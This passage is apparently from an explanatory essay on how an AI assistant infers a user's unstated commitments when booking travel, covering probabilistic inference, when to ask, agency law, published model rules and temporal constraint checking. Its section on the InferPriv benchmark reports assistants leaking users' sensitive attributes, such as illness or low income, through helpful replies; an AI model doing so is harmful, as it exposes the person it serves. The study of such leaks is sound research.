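This multiplication assumes that the weeks are independent. Scobee and Sastry make the same assumption about journeys, as does *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on their method. Ana's Thursdays probably aren't independent. She may have spent those two months on a project whose meetings always ended early, which alone would explain all eight weeks. If the eight weeks provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, the probability of a duty falls from 0.91 to 0.61, or to 0.39 if they provide only as much as two.

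The result also depends on how often Ana would be home in time without a duty. If she works from home on Thursdays, that figure might be 90% instead of 60%, and the same eight weeks would raise the probability only from 20% to 28%. The 20% starting figure matters too. An assistant that knew Ana's daughter was at a school that closes at 17:30 might start at 50%, and would then end at about 98%. It is reasonable to base the starting figure on the commitments people in her position usually have, but this can build in a stereotype. If the assistant started with a higher figure for mothers than for fathers, it would protect Ana's school run and book over her husband's identical one.

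A habit could also explain the data. Perhaps Ana likes to be home early on Thursdays but would happily stay out for a good reason. Suppose the assistant gives the duty and the habit a 20% chance each, leaves 60% for neither, and expects her to be home in time on 95% of Thursdays under either explanation. After eight punctual weeks, the duty and the habit each have a probability of about 0.48, and the chance of neither is 0.04. The assistant can be confident that one of the two explains Ana's Thursdays, but it has learned nothing about which. Another 80 punctual Thursdays wouldn't help, since they would be equally likely under both explanations.

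To tell a duty from a habit, the assistant needs a week in which the two would lead Ana to act differently. If a client invites her to an excellent dinner on a Thursday, she might decline 90% of the time if she has a duty and 30% of the time if she has only a habit. A single refusal would triple the odds that she has a duty rather than a habit, which is why refusals rank above regularities as evidence.

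### Constraints that language models extract from text

People put many of their commitments in writing, and language models can extract those directly. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel planner that divides the work among several language-model agents. A search agent finds flights, hotels and restaurants, and a Constraint Manager agent then lists the conditions the trip must meet. A planner proposes an itinerary, and a checker compares it with the list. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the Constraint Manager raised the share of fully acceptable plans from 30% to 44%.

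The Constraint Manager must list only constraints that it can explicitly identify in the request or the search results, and it must not consider whether the schedule is practical. Its instructions also include one assumption, that every trip ends where it began.

For a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach with a budget of $1,400, the agent listed ten constraints, including the budget and that the hotel must not require a stay of more than two nights. The traveller hadn't mentioned the second, but it follows from the dates and the hotels' rules. ATLAS can therefore find constraints that the user left out, but only constraints that come from the trip itself. If Ana used it, it would probably list being in Lyon by 10:00 and returning to Paris. It wouldn't list the school run, her promise to Ben or her €180 unless someone gave it her calendar, messages and accounts.

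Even with these instructions, the agent sometimes lists constraints that nobody has. When five people asked for a trip from Charlotte to Hilton Head, the first search found only a driving route, and the Constraint Manager listed driving as a requirement. It had treated the only option found as a condition the travellers had set. After a second search found flights, the agent allowed both, and the final plan used flights, which the first list would have ruled out. An assistant could make the same mistake with Ana's past bookings if all the ones it had were with one railway company.

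*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive constraints before a plan begins. Each constraint is "atomic", meaning that it contains one condition that can't be divided. For each step, the system selects the constraints that seem relevant and checks the result against them. An assistant that splits "home in time for school and within budget" into two constraints would know whether a train failed on arrival time or on fare, whereas the combined constraint might show only that it failed. Selecting the relevant constraints is riskier, because a model could decide that the school constraint is irrelevant to buying a train ticket.

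In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) extracted constraints from a simulated assistant's memory to find out which personal facts each task required. They gave each memory statement separately to three language models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and told them to report only restrictions that the statement directly supported. They kept any constraint that at least one model found. Of 300 statements, 66 yielded a constraint. The models then judged whether each constraint was necessary for each of ten tasks, and all three agreed on 94.5% of the constraint-task pairs.

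Keeping every commitment that any model finds reduces the chance of missing a real one, but it also keeps each model's mistakes. That is sensible for a benchmark that needs a complete list, whereas in an assistant's filter, every mistake could rule out a good train.

ATLAS and InferPriv both limit extraction to what the text supports, so neither would list a school run because of eight punctual Thursdays. The statistical methods can use those Thursdays, but they need to be given the school run as a possible explanation. A language model could suggest it, and the statistical methods could then estimate how likely it is. The assistant should store the evidence with the result, since a pick-up time that Ana wrote in a message is much more reliable than one inferred from her movements.

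### What other people can infer from the assistant's messages

An assistant that infers commitments has to read and remember a lot about its principal, and some of this can show in what it writes to others. Huang and colleagues designed InferPriv to measure how much. They gave ten invented people 27 ordinary memory statements each, then added three records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or low income. The assistant had to answer a routine message, such as one about a hotel or a company dinner. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, saw only the reply and had up to three guesses at the person's private attributes. The benchmark has 950 cases.

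The researchers counted leaks only in tasks that the assistant could complete without satisfying any constraint in the sensitive records. They collected five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. They then subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the attribute when the assistant had no sensitive records, to allow for lucky guesses. They tested every model with two prompts, an ordinary one and one with an instruction to share only the personal details the recipient needed.

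| Model | Attribute named, ordinary prompt | Attribute inferred, ordinary prompt | Attribute named, privacy prompt | Attribute inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

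With the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the guesser could still infer it in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases. The models gave it away through helpful requests, such as asking for a hotel refrigerator to store medical supplies. With the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the guesser's first guess was still right in 35.4% of cases, down only from 42.2%. These figures describe the worst of five replies, so a single reply would probably leak the attribute less often.

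One of the clues that pointed to low income was a remark that an option "works best for my budget". Ana's assistant could easily write something similar to her client if it explained why she needed a particular train. The assistant can use a compatibility check to rule out a train without telling anyone why, but the risk arises when it explains or negotiates. If the client wants to extend the meeting, the assistant can reply that Ana has to leave by 14:30, without adding that a child will be waiting outside a particular school at 17:30.

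Even replies that give no reason reveal something when they form a pattern. If the assistant has declined a colleague's late Thursday meetings eight times, the colleague can infer what the assistant inferred about Ana.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a separate model could rewrite replies before they go out, or that the assistant could see only the memories a task requires. Under the second suggestion, the assistant might not see the school run, and then it couldn't plan around it. It would be safer to let one component use all of Ana's commitments to choose the train, and give the component that writes to the client only the departure time.

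Ana also loses some privacy to the assistant, even if nobody else learns anything. The assistant needs two months of her location history to find that she was punctual on eight Thursdays, while a single calendar entry would have given it the day, the hour and the reason. An assistant therefore has good reason to check her statements and bookings first, and not to look at her location history if those are enough.

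## Deciding whether to assume, look up or ask

Ana has been punctual on eight Thursdays, so her assistant is 91% sure that she has a duty at 17:30. It still has to book her train home from Lyon. It can assume she has the duty, look for better evidence, or ask her.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the fares have changed, and the early return train now costs €55 more than the one that reaches Paris at 18:00. Suppose also that a missed pick-up would leave Ana €400 worse off, even after the saving on the fare, and that answering a question takes €3 worth of her attention. The table shows what she would lose compared with having an assistant that already knew whether she had the duty.

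| What the assistant does | Loss if she has the duty | Loss if she doesn't | Expected loss at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the early train without asking | €0 | €55 | €4.95 |
| Books the late train without asking | €400 | €0 | €364 |
| Asks, then books the right train | €3 | €3 | €3 |

If the assistant assumes the duty applies, it has a 9% chance of wasting €55, which is an average loss of about €5. Asking is better, but only by about €2.

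Let p be the probability of the duty, E the extra fare, M the loss from a missed pick-up and q the cost of a question. Asking beats booking the early train if q is less than (1 − p)E, and it beats booking the late train if q is less than pM. The assistant should therefore ask when

q/M < p < 1 − q/E

With Ana's numbers, the lower threshold is 3/400 = 0.0075 and the upper one is 1 − 3/55 ≈ 0.945. Above 0.945 the assistant should exclude the late train without asking, and below 0.0075 it should book that train without asking.

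Nearly every probability lies between the two thresholds, so the doubts about those eight Thursdays are unlikely to change what the assistant should do. If the weeks weren't independent and the true figure is 61% or 39%, it should still ask. It should assume the duty only with stronger evidence, such as knowing when the school closes, which would raise the figure to 98%.

If Ana is on a plane and can't answer, the assistant has to compare the two trains directly. The early one is better if (1 − p)E < pM, which here means p is above 55/455, or about 12%. A question is also worth most at that threshold, because either guess would cost about €48 on average.

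Ana has never told the assistant that avoiding a missed pick-up is worth €400 to her, but the upper threshold doesn't depend on that figure. At 91%, the choice between assuming and asking depends only on the fares and on how much a question bothers her. Raising the €400 to €4,000 would change only the lower threshold, to 0.00075.

The €400 price on the school run only helps decide how much effort to put into finding out whether Ana has that duty. Once she confirms it, the filter rules out the late train at any fare. The method accepts a very small risk of leaving a child at the school gate, and a designer who finds even 0.75% too high should use a figure larger than €400.

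A wrong assumption is also cheaper if Ana can undo it. If she could exchange the early ticket for the late one for €10, assuming she has the school run would cost about 90 cents on average. The assistant should then book the early train and tell her it allowed for the school run. She would have only one line to read, but she would need to read it while she can still exchange the ticket.

### Looking before asking

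Checking Ana's calendar costs almost nothing if the assistant already has access to it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the calendar shows the duty if she has it, and a 5% chance that it shows an out-of-date entry if she doesn't. The probability after finding an entry is

0.91 × 0.8 / (0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.05) ≈ 0.994

This probability is above 94.5%, so the assistant can book the early train without asking. If it finds no entry, the probability falls to 68%, so it should ask.

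The assistant will find an entry 73% of the time. Out-of-date entries cost Ana 25 cents on average, and the remaining questions cost her about 80 cents, so the total is about €1.05 instead of €3. The assistant would also interrupt her only about a quarter of the time.

People often don't write down what they do every week, so a missing calendar entry is only weak evidence that the principal is free. An assistant that treated an empty calendar as proof of a free afternoon would book an 18:00 train that could conflict with a weekly commitment.

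Even an easy lookup is pointless if no result could change the booking. Once the assistant has found the calendar entry, it gains little by also searching Ana's messages for a mention of the school. It should look up facts that Ana may not know. The railway can confirm when a train arrives, and the school's website probably gives its closing time, but only Ana and Ben know what they agreed over lunch.

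### Wrong answers and too many questions

Ana's answers have always been right so far, but she may reply between two meetings without thinking about Thursday. Suppose she is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not she has the duty. If she replies that she has nothing on at 17:30, the probability of a duty falls only from 91% to 53%. That is still far above 12%, so the assistant should book the early train whatever she replies, without spending €3 of her attention on the question.

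Suppose instead that the assistant always acts on her answer, and that she is wrong with probability e. The expected loss is then

3 + e(0.91 × 400 + 0.09 × 55) ≈ 3 + 369e

This is less than the €4.95 from assuming the duty only if e is below about 0.5%. The limit is this low because the question can save at most €55, while a mistaken "no" leads to a missed pick-up. At 61%, Ana could be wrong almost 7% of the time and asking would still be worthwhile.

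The wording of the question therefore matters a lot. If the assistant asks whether the 18:00 train is all right, she may well say yes because she is thinking about fares. Asking whether she has to collect her daughter at 17:30 on Thursday reminds her of the commitment she might overlook.

A trip can also raise many questions, about the seat, the taxi, Ben's train and the budget as well as the school. If Ana is losing patience and the next question would cost her €6, the upper threshold falls to 0.89 and the assistant should assume the duty applies. It makes sense to ask first about whatever would do the most harm if the assistant got it wrong. Alternatively, the assistant can list its assumptions in one message and let her correct them. That saves time with three assumptions, but with 20 she will probably approve the list without reading it, which makes her answers less reliable.

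Judging each question separately can undervalue some of them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that a question may be useful because its answer makes a later question useful. Asking whether Ana's partner is in Paris on Thursday settles nothing by itself. But if he is, the assistant can ask whether he will collect their daughter, and the answer could make the late train an option. The paper's method trains assistants to keep their questions within the amount of effort users choose to give, which seems better than a fixed €3 for everyone.

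### How language-model agents do at asking

Researchers have built versions of this calculation into language-model agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. They object to the common method of asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a set level, because developers have to tune that level for each task. They also object to methods that ignore how much is at stake. Ana's case supports them, since the assistant should ask at 91% when the fare difference is €55, but assume the duty from 85% upwards when it is €20.

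Dong and colleagues tested their method on the guessing game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives on all four, and scored up to 1.36 utility points higher when asking questions carried a large penalty. The method needed no tuning for each new task, which is encouraging for an assistant that books trains.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar agent called REVOIR. It keeps a set of beliefs, written in ordinary language, about what the user wants, and simulates how much better it could act if the user answered a question. It asks only if the improvement justifies the burden of asking. REVOIR completed more tasks, matched users' preferences better and asked fewer questions than several alternatives.

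One of those alternatives chose questions by expected information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. This method can pick the wrong question. If the assistant has no idea whether Ana prefers a window or an aisle seat, her answer provides one bit of information, while her answer about the school run provides only 0.44 bits because the assistant is already 91% sure of it. But if the wrong seat costs her €1, asking about the seat saves €0.50 on average, while asking about the school run saves €4.95.

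Information gain may still be better than no guide. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models that get no signal for reducing uncertainty tend to ask generic, safe questions that tell them little. Such an assistant might ask Ana whether she has any other preferences, and she might mention the window seat. In the paper's example, the agent asks a targeted question after a call to a software tool fails for lack of information. That trigger wouldn't help Ana, because booking the 18:00 train would cause no error.

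Some agents act even when they have almost no information about their task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with an uninterpretable placeholder and let each model either act or ask. Each model responded ten times to each of 400 situations, drawn from text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments and from a simulated web shop. In some responses, the model acknowledged that the task information was missing and then acted anyway. An assistant therefore needs a rule for what to do when it notices that information is missing.

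*LHAW* (2026) measured how much asking helps on long tasks. It removed some of the information from tasks in existing benchmarks and gave the agents a tool for asking the user. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved 91% of tasks in at least one of three attempts with the tool, 22 percentage points more than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score without the tool, 79%, and gained nothing from having it.

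GPT-5.2 asked more often than the other models on every benchmark. On a benchmark of office work, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials but had the highest gain per question of any model on any benchmark. *LHAW* concludes from this that asking selectively matters as well as being willing to ask. But gain per question is a poor target by itself, because a model can raise its average by asking one excellent question and skipping four good ones. Ana should want every question worth more than her €3. All three models are about a year old, so their ranking is of little use now.

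A question is useful only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied this with 700 programming tasks with incomplete requests, where a simulated user answered the agent's questions before it began work. The researchers examined what makes a question answerable and measured which kinds of information helped most, using Shapley values, which average how much a piece of information adds across different combinations of the others. Too many questions wasted the user's effort, and irrelevant material in the answers could cancel out what the agent had gained. An assistant that asked Ana for her whole week's plans before booking a train might have the same problem.

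An agent also has to recognise when it doesn't need to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask and tests it on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions. Agents trained with CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Both figures were the highest among the methods compared. The second is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. Some other methods asked at similar rates but differed widely in how often they were right to ask.

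These experiments give good evidence that agents can learn to ask better questions about gaps in a request. But Ana's request has no obvious gap. It gives the cities, the day and the hours of the meeting, so an agent trained to spot vague instructions might reasonably classify it as complete. The missing fact is about her afternoon, not her trip, so the assistant has to suspect that the fact exists before any of these methods can help it decide whether to ask about it.

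### What a human agent may assume

Human agents also act on incomplete instructions, and courts have had to decide which of their assumptions were justified. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, sets out the American rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, which isn't a statute but is often cited by courts. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, so it doesn't make Ana's software her legal agent, but it is still a useful standard for judging what the software assumes.

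Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives an agent actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief must fit what the principal has conveyed to the agent. If Ana's assistant paid for the early train because of a current calendar entry, its assumption would have been reasonable even if her partner had privately agreed to do the pick-up.

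Section 2.02, which Open Casebook quotes in teaching materials, extends this authority to whatever the principal's instructions imply and to acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, it must follow that meaning. Otherwise, it must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it has notice of.

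Open Casebook gives the example of an instruction to fix the brakes. The instruction plainly covers ordering the parts, although nobody mentioned them. But the purpose of the job keeps it from covering a research laboratory to develop a new kind of brake, even though nobody ruled that out and the laboratory might produce excellent brakes.

An agent with implied authority can commit the principal to terms she has never seen. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners. By the same reasoning, a human agent whom Ana asked to book a train could accept the railway's usual conditions for her. The agent couldn't buy her a first-class annual pass, because that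 isn't a normal part of arranging one trip.

The 18:00 train is a harder case than the laboratory because booking it is exactly the kind of thing Ana asked for. Whether the agent can reasonably believe she wants that train depends on what it knows about her afternoon. It can if it has no reason to suspect a school run, but not if it has seen the weekly calendar entry, because the train would make her miss the pick-up.

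The Restatement's definition of notice includes facts that an agent should know in order to fulfil a duty to someone else. An agent responsible for Ana's diary therefore couldn't excuse the booking by saying that it hadn't read the diary. The rule against conflicting intentions, by contrast, rewarded an assistant for never opening the calendar.

The legal standard is looser than the calculation in one respect. If the assistant saw a 5% chance of a duty, booking the late train would cost €20 on average, so it should ask. A human travel agent with the same suspicion might not ask, and could probably still show that the booking was reasonable. Many small enquiries are impractical for a person because they take time, but an assistant that can check a calendar in a second has less excuse for skipping them.

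### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

The two companies publish rules for how their models should handle what a user leaves unsaid. OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

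OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned about a model that deletes every file when asked to clean up the desktop. It told models to identify actions that depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. A later version adds a section on context, including memories, files and past conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

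OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. Checking makes sense because, if there is a 2% chance that the new details on a €900 bill are fraudulent, paying without asking costs €18 on average.

The new Spec also limits how far a model may guess. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model should not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. If the model expects the user wouldn't endorse a request on reflection, it should check with her. This fits Bratman's distinction between what a person has settled on and what she would probably choose. Even if an assistant is sure Ana would skip the school run for a good enough dinner, she hasn't yet decided to skip it.

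Anthropic's rules for its model, Claude, come closer to describing commitments like the school run. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should attend to more than the literal request, including "background desiderata", which are standards that a user hasn't stated and might not mention even if asked about her goals. Their example is a programmer who expects Claude to keep using the same programming language. If Ana's school run is like this, she might not mention it when asked generally what she wants from the trip, which is another reason to ask about 17:30 directly.

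Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that needless check-ins on simple tasks make Claude "more annoying and less useful", and they don't regard unhelpfulness as automatically safe.

Askell and Carlsmith illustrate scope with a user who asks Claude to fix one bug. If Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Ana's assistant could likewise mention that her return clashes with a dentist's appointment without moving the appointment. The principle in OpenAI's Spec about controlling and communicating side effects would probably lead to the same result. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision lowered this principle from the root level, which no user can override, to the user level, where an explicit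 instruction can. He regrets the change, but for an assistant it seems defensible as long as the user knows what she is waiving, because Ana may want to accept a side effect on her own plans. That reason doesn't cover side effects on Ben's morning.

Both companies want their models to infer unstated wishes without inventing too many, but they differ on what should prompt a question. OpenAI's list includes expense and sensitivity, so a costly booking can justify a question even when the request is clearly worded. Anthropic's main test is ambiguity, and the wording of Ana's request isn't ambiguous. Claude would have to consider the school run when working out the most plausible reading, which at 91% favors booking the early train and mentioning why.

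The difference would be larger if Ana had asked for the cheapest train home. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's rules don't let a preference inferred from context override an explicit instruction of equal or higher standing, so an assistant under those rules would have to ask before booking the early train. Under Anthropic's rules, it could perhaps read "the cheapest" as the cheapest train that gets her to the school, as a human colleague who knew about her daughter would. Asking seems better here, because the more explicit her instruction is, the more likely it is that she has made other arrangements for the pick-up.

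Neither company gives a number for how sure a model should be before it assumes something, or for how much a question burdens the principal. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The bill with changed bank details is one of the easy examples. A more useful example would combine a 91% chance of a school run, a €55 fare difference and a principal who has already answered two questions that morning.

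## Checking an option against the commitments

Suppose Ana has confirmed the school run, and her assistant has also learned of her promise to Ben and her €180. It still has to work out which trains fit all three. Under the consistency that Bratman and colleagues require of plans, an option is compatible if

some way of completing the existing plans is consistent with both the option and the beliefs

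The words "some way" matter because plans are partial. The lunch that would use up someone's cash is compatible with a plan to buy a book that doesn't specify how to pay, because she could still use a card. But if she knows that the bookshop takes only cash, the lunch is incompatible with the plan, even though she hasn't decided how to pay. If she wrongly believes that the shop takes cards, the check won't rule out the lunch, and she won't have the cash to buy the book.

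### Four pairs of trains

Two trains would get Ana to Lyon in time for her meeting. Train X costs €90, and train Y, which Ben is taking, costs €70. On the way home, train A costs €95 and reaches Paris at 16:00, while train B costs €40 and arrives at 18:00. The school is 45 minutes from the station, and Ana has to be there by 17:30.

| Outbound | Return | Total fare | Reaches the school | Travels out with Ben | Commitments broken |
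|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | €185 | 16:45 | No | Budget, promise |
| X | B | €130 | 18:45 | No | School run, promise |
| Y | A | €165 | 16:45 | Yes | None |
| Y | B | €110 | 18:45 | Yes | School run |

Only Y with A meets every commitment. X with A fits the timetable, and Ana could afford either ticket alone, but together they cost €5 too much.

Suppose Ben then tells Ana that she doesn't have to travel with him. Train X no longer breaks any commitment by itself, so an assistant that checked one ticket at a time would approve it. But buying X would leave Ana with €90, which isn't enough for A, and B would get her to the school more than an hour late. The definition above rules out X before the assistant buys anything, because no return train completes the plan.

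Automated planners have the same problem on longer trips, where early choices can leave no workable ones for later days. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) presents a planner tested on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips. Budget constraints caused 45% of the failures of ReAct, a common agent design that alternates between reasoning and acting. On requests with five or more constraints, ReAct produced a valid plan 2.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for HiMAP-Travel.

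A check can also report what an accepted option commits the principal to. *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (Pollack, 2001) describes a prototype, the Plan Management Agent, which compared each new commitment with the user's earlier ones. If the new commitment fitted only under certain conditions, the program reported them to the user as "forced constraints". If it didn't fit, the program suggested ways to resolve the conflict, such as moving a medical test that was too close to another one. Before paying for Y, Ana may want to know that booking it would force her to take A home and leave her only €15 for other travel.

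### Why agents fail on whole plans

An agent can be good at meeting individual constraints and still produce many plans that violate at least one. If it meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it meets all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to plan trips to the minute, with itemised costs. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 88.5% for general feasibility, which included opening hours and correct sums, and met all of the user's personal requirements in 83.3% of cases. But only 35.0% of its plans were correct in every respect, because a single clash or overspend made a plan incorrect.

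Later results were better but still poor. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 800 trips in an invented but consistent world of flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. GPT-5.6 produced a fully workable plan for 46.2% of the 533 trips that were possible, and the median agent for 6.6%. Needs the traveller hadn't stated caused most of GPT-5.6's failures, but in 13.3% of cases it failed the test of whether travellers could get from one place to the next in time. The weakest agent failed that test in 93.8%. All the agents could freely use a tool that calculated travel times exactly as the scoring program did, so they could have caught these errors.

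GPT-5.6 did much better on the 267 impossible trips, refusing and giving the right reason 97.0% of the time. But these trips were always impossible because of a missing hotel, attraction, car type or flight, or a budget below the lowest possible cost. The problem with train X is harder to spot because it appears only when the assistant considers both return trains, one of which is too expensive and the other too late.

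Newer models may do better, but an ordinary program can do the final check instead. The language model can read Ana's messages and propose trains, while the program adds up the fares and compares the times. Qi and colleagues note that travel planners with this sort of support have scored well above unaided language models on TravelPlanner. The program will still get the wrong answer if the model gives it the wrong pick-up time.

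### Checking times with a network

The timetable part of the check has a well-known method. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, represent a schedule as a set of moments and limits on the gaps between them. In a simple temporal network, every limit has the form

tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ w

This means that moment j comes at most w minutes after moment i. If w is negative, j must come at least |w| minutes before i. *Recent Advances in Temporal Networks* (Hunsberger, 2023) lists deadlines, durations, earliest start times and the order of events among the things such a network can represent.

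To check train B, let z be noon, r the moment Ana reaches the station in Paris, and s the moment she reaches the school. There are three limits:

- s − z ≤ 330, because she must be at the school by 17:30.
- r − s ≤ −45, because the journey from the station takes at least 45 minutes.
- z − r ≤ −360, because B arrives no earlier than 18:00.

The left sides of the three limits add up to zero, because each moment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right sides add up to −75. The three limits can't all hold, because zero would have to be at most −75, and Ana would be 75 minutes late. For train A, the right side of the third limit is −240 and the total is 45, so she would have 45 minutes to spare.

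Dechter and colleagues draw each moment as a point and each limit as an arrow with a number on it. The three limits above form a loop from noon to the school, back to the station and then back to noon. If the numbers around any loop add up to less than zero, no schedule can meet all the limits, as with train B. If no loop has a negative total, the shortest distance from the starting point to each moment gives the latest time that moment can occur, and these times form a schedule that meets every limit.

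A program can look for negative loops without listing all the loops or trying every schedule. The usual algorithm, Floyd–Warshall, takes each pair of moments and tests whether going through a third moment gives a shorter distance. With n moments this takes about n³ steps, so a day with 50 moments needs about 125,000 steps, which a computer can do quickly. Trying every schedule would take far longer, since even ten possible times for each of the 50 moments would give 10⁵⁰ combinations. Floyd–Warshall runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

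Adding a train to a network that has already passed the check is easier still. As Hunsberger (2004) explains, a new limit w from moment i to moment j keeps the network consistent if and only if

0 ≤ D(j, i) + w

Here D(j, i) is the shortest distance from j back to i, which the program has already calculated. In Ana's network, she must reach the station by 16:45, or 285 minutes after noon. Train B gives 285 − 360 = −75 and fails, while train A gives 285 − 240 = 45 and passes. The assistant can test every train on the timetable with one addition and one comparison each. For checking times, this easily meets the 1988 design's requirement that the filter take little computation compared with deliberation.

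The network covers only times, so the assistant also has to add up the fares and check whether Ana is on Ben's train. It must accept a pair of trains only if the pair passes all three tests.

### Schedules with alternatives

Many plans leave open which of two things will happen. In Dechter and colleagues' example, John goes to work either by car, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, or by bus, which takes at least an hour. Fred either drives, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, or shares a car, which takes 40 to 50. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred got to work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. If John took the bus, he arrived no earlier than 8:10. If Fred shared a car, he left by 7:30, so John arrived no later than 7:50. John therefore can't have taken the bus if Fred shared a car, but the other three combinations are possible.

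A program can test each combination as a separate simple network, but 20 choices between two alternatives give more than a million networks. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Pollack (2004) explains in *Increasing the Efficiency, Functionality, and Scope of Plan Management Agents* that such choices arise whenever two activities can't overlap, because either one could come first. She and her colleagues built a program that solved these problems about 100 times faster than the best earlier one, partly by remembering combinations that had already failed. Most of Ana's Thursday has fixed times, so her assistant would have few alternatives to test.

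Some options depend on news that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose Ana's partner may be able to collect their daughter on Thursday. Train A works either way, but train B works only if he can collect her. Pollack's project distinguishes three kinds of consistency for such plans. A plan is strongly consistent if one schedule works whatever happens, so taking train A is strongly consistent. A plan is weakly consistent if each outcome has a schedule that works. It is dynamically consistent if the planner will also learn the outcome early enough to choose the right schedule. Waiting for his answer before picking a train is weakly consistent, but it isn't dynamically consistent if he can't answer until after train A has left Lyon. The assistant therefore has to record both what Ana might learn and when she will learn it.

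### Allowing for delays

Ana can choose her train but not how late it will be. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) makes this point about commuters, who can't control traffic, and describes an extended network in which some durations are up to "nature", each within a fixed range. If the assistant required a plan to work for every duration in the range, and train A could be up to 90 minutes late, A would fail the check. Ana would have no train left and could never go to Lyon on a Thursday.

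A limit on risk is more practical. Pollack points out that a planner can't tell from ranges alone how likely a plan is to succeed, so her project turned to networks with probabilities. The exact chance of success is hard to compute, but the project found ways to calculate upper and lower bounds, which a planner can use to accept or reject a plan. If train A has a 3% chance of being more than 45 minutes late, and the assistant accepts up to a 5% risk of missing the pick-up, train A passes.

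The 3% is an estimate. If it comes from three long delays in 100 past journeys, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. A cautious assistant would look for a longer record before relying on a margin of two percentage points.

It also matters what the 5% covers. If Ana also has a 3% chance of arriving late for her meeting, each commitment passes on its own, but the chance that at least one of them fails could be as high as 6%. *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (2020) handles this with Boole's inequality:

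P(at least one deadline missed) ≤ the sum of the chances of missing each one

A scheduler can therefore set one limit for the whole plan and divide it among the deadlines. If Ana's assistant allowed 5% for the whole day and gave 3% to the school run, only 2% would be left for the meeting, so she would need an earlier train out.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) allows several risk limits in one plan, with each part of the plan under exactly one. That seems better for an assistant than a single limit, because few people would accept as high a risk of leaving a child stranded at school as of being late for coffee. A single limit for the day would also allow a riskier train home if the outbound train were safer, which Ana might not want.

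### Wrongly admitted and wrongly excluded options

Often a designer can make a filter less leaky (wrongly admitting fewer options) only by making it more clogged (wrongly excluding more). If the assistant requires a large margin between Ana's arrival and the pick-up, it will miss few clashes but also reject trains that would have been fine. Requiring an hour, for example, would exclude train A, the only return that works.

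Suppose a designer tests two margins on 100 bookings. Each wrongly excluded train costs the principal €55 in extra fares, and the assistant books every train it wrongly admits.

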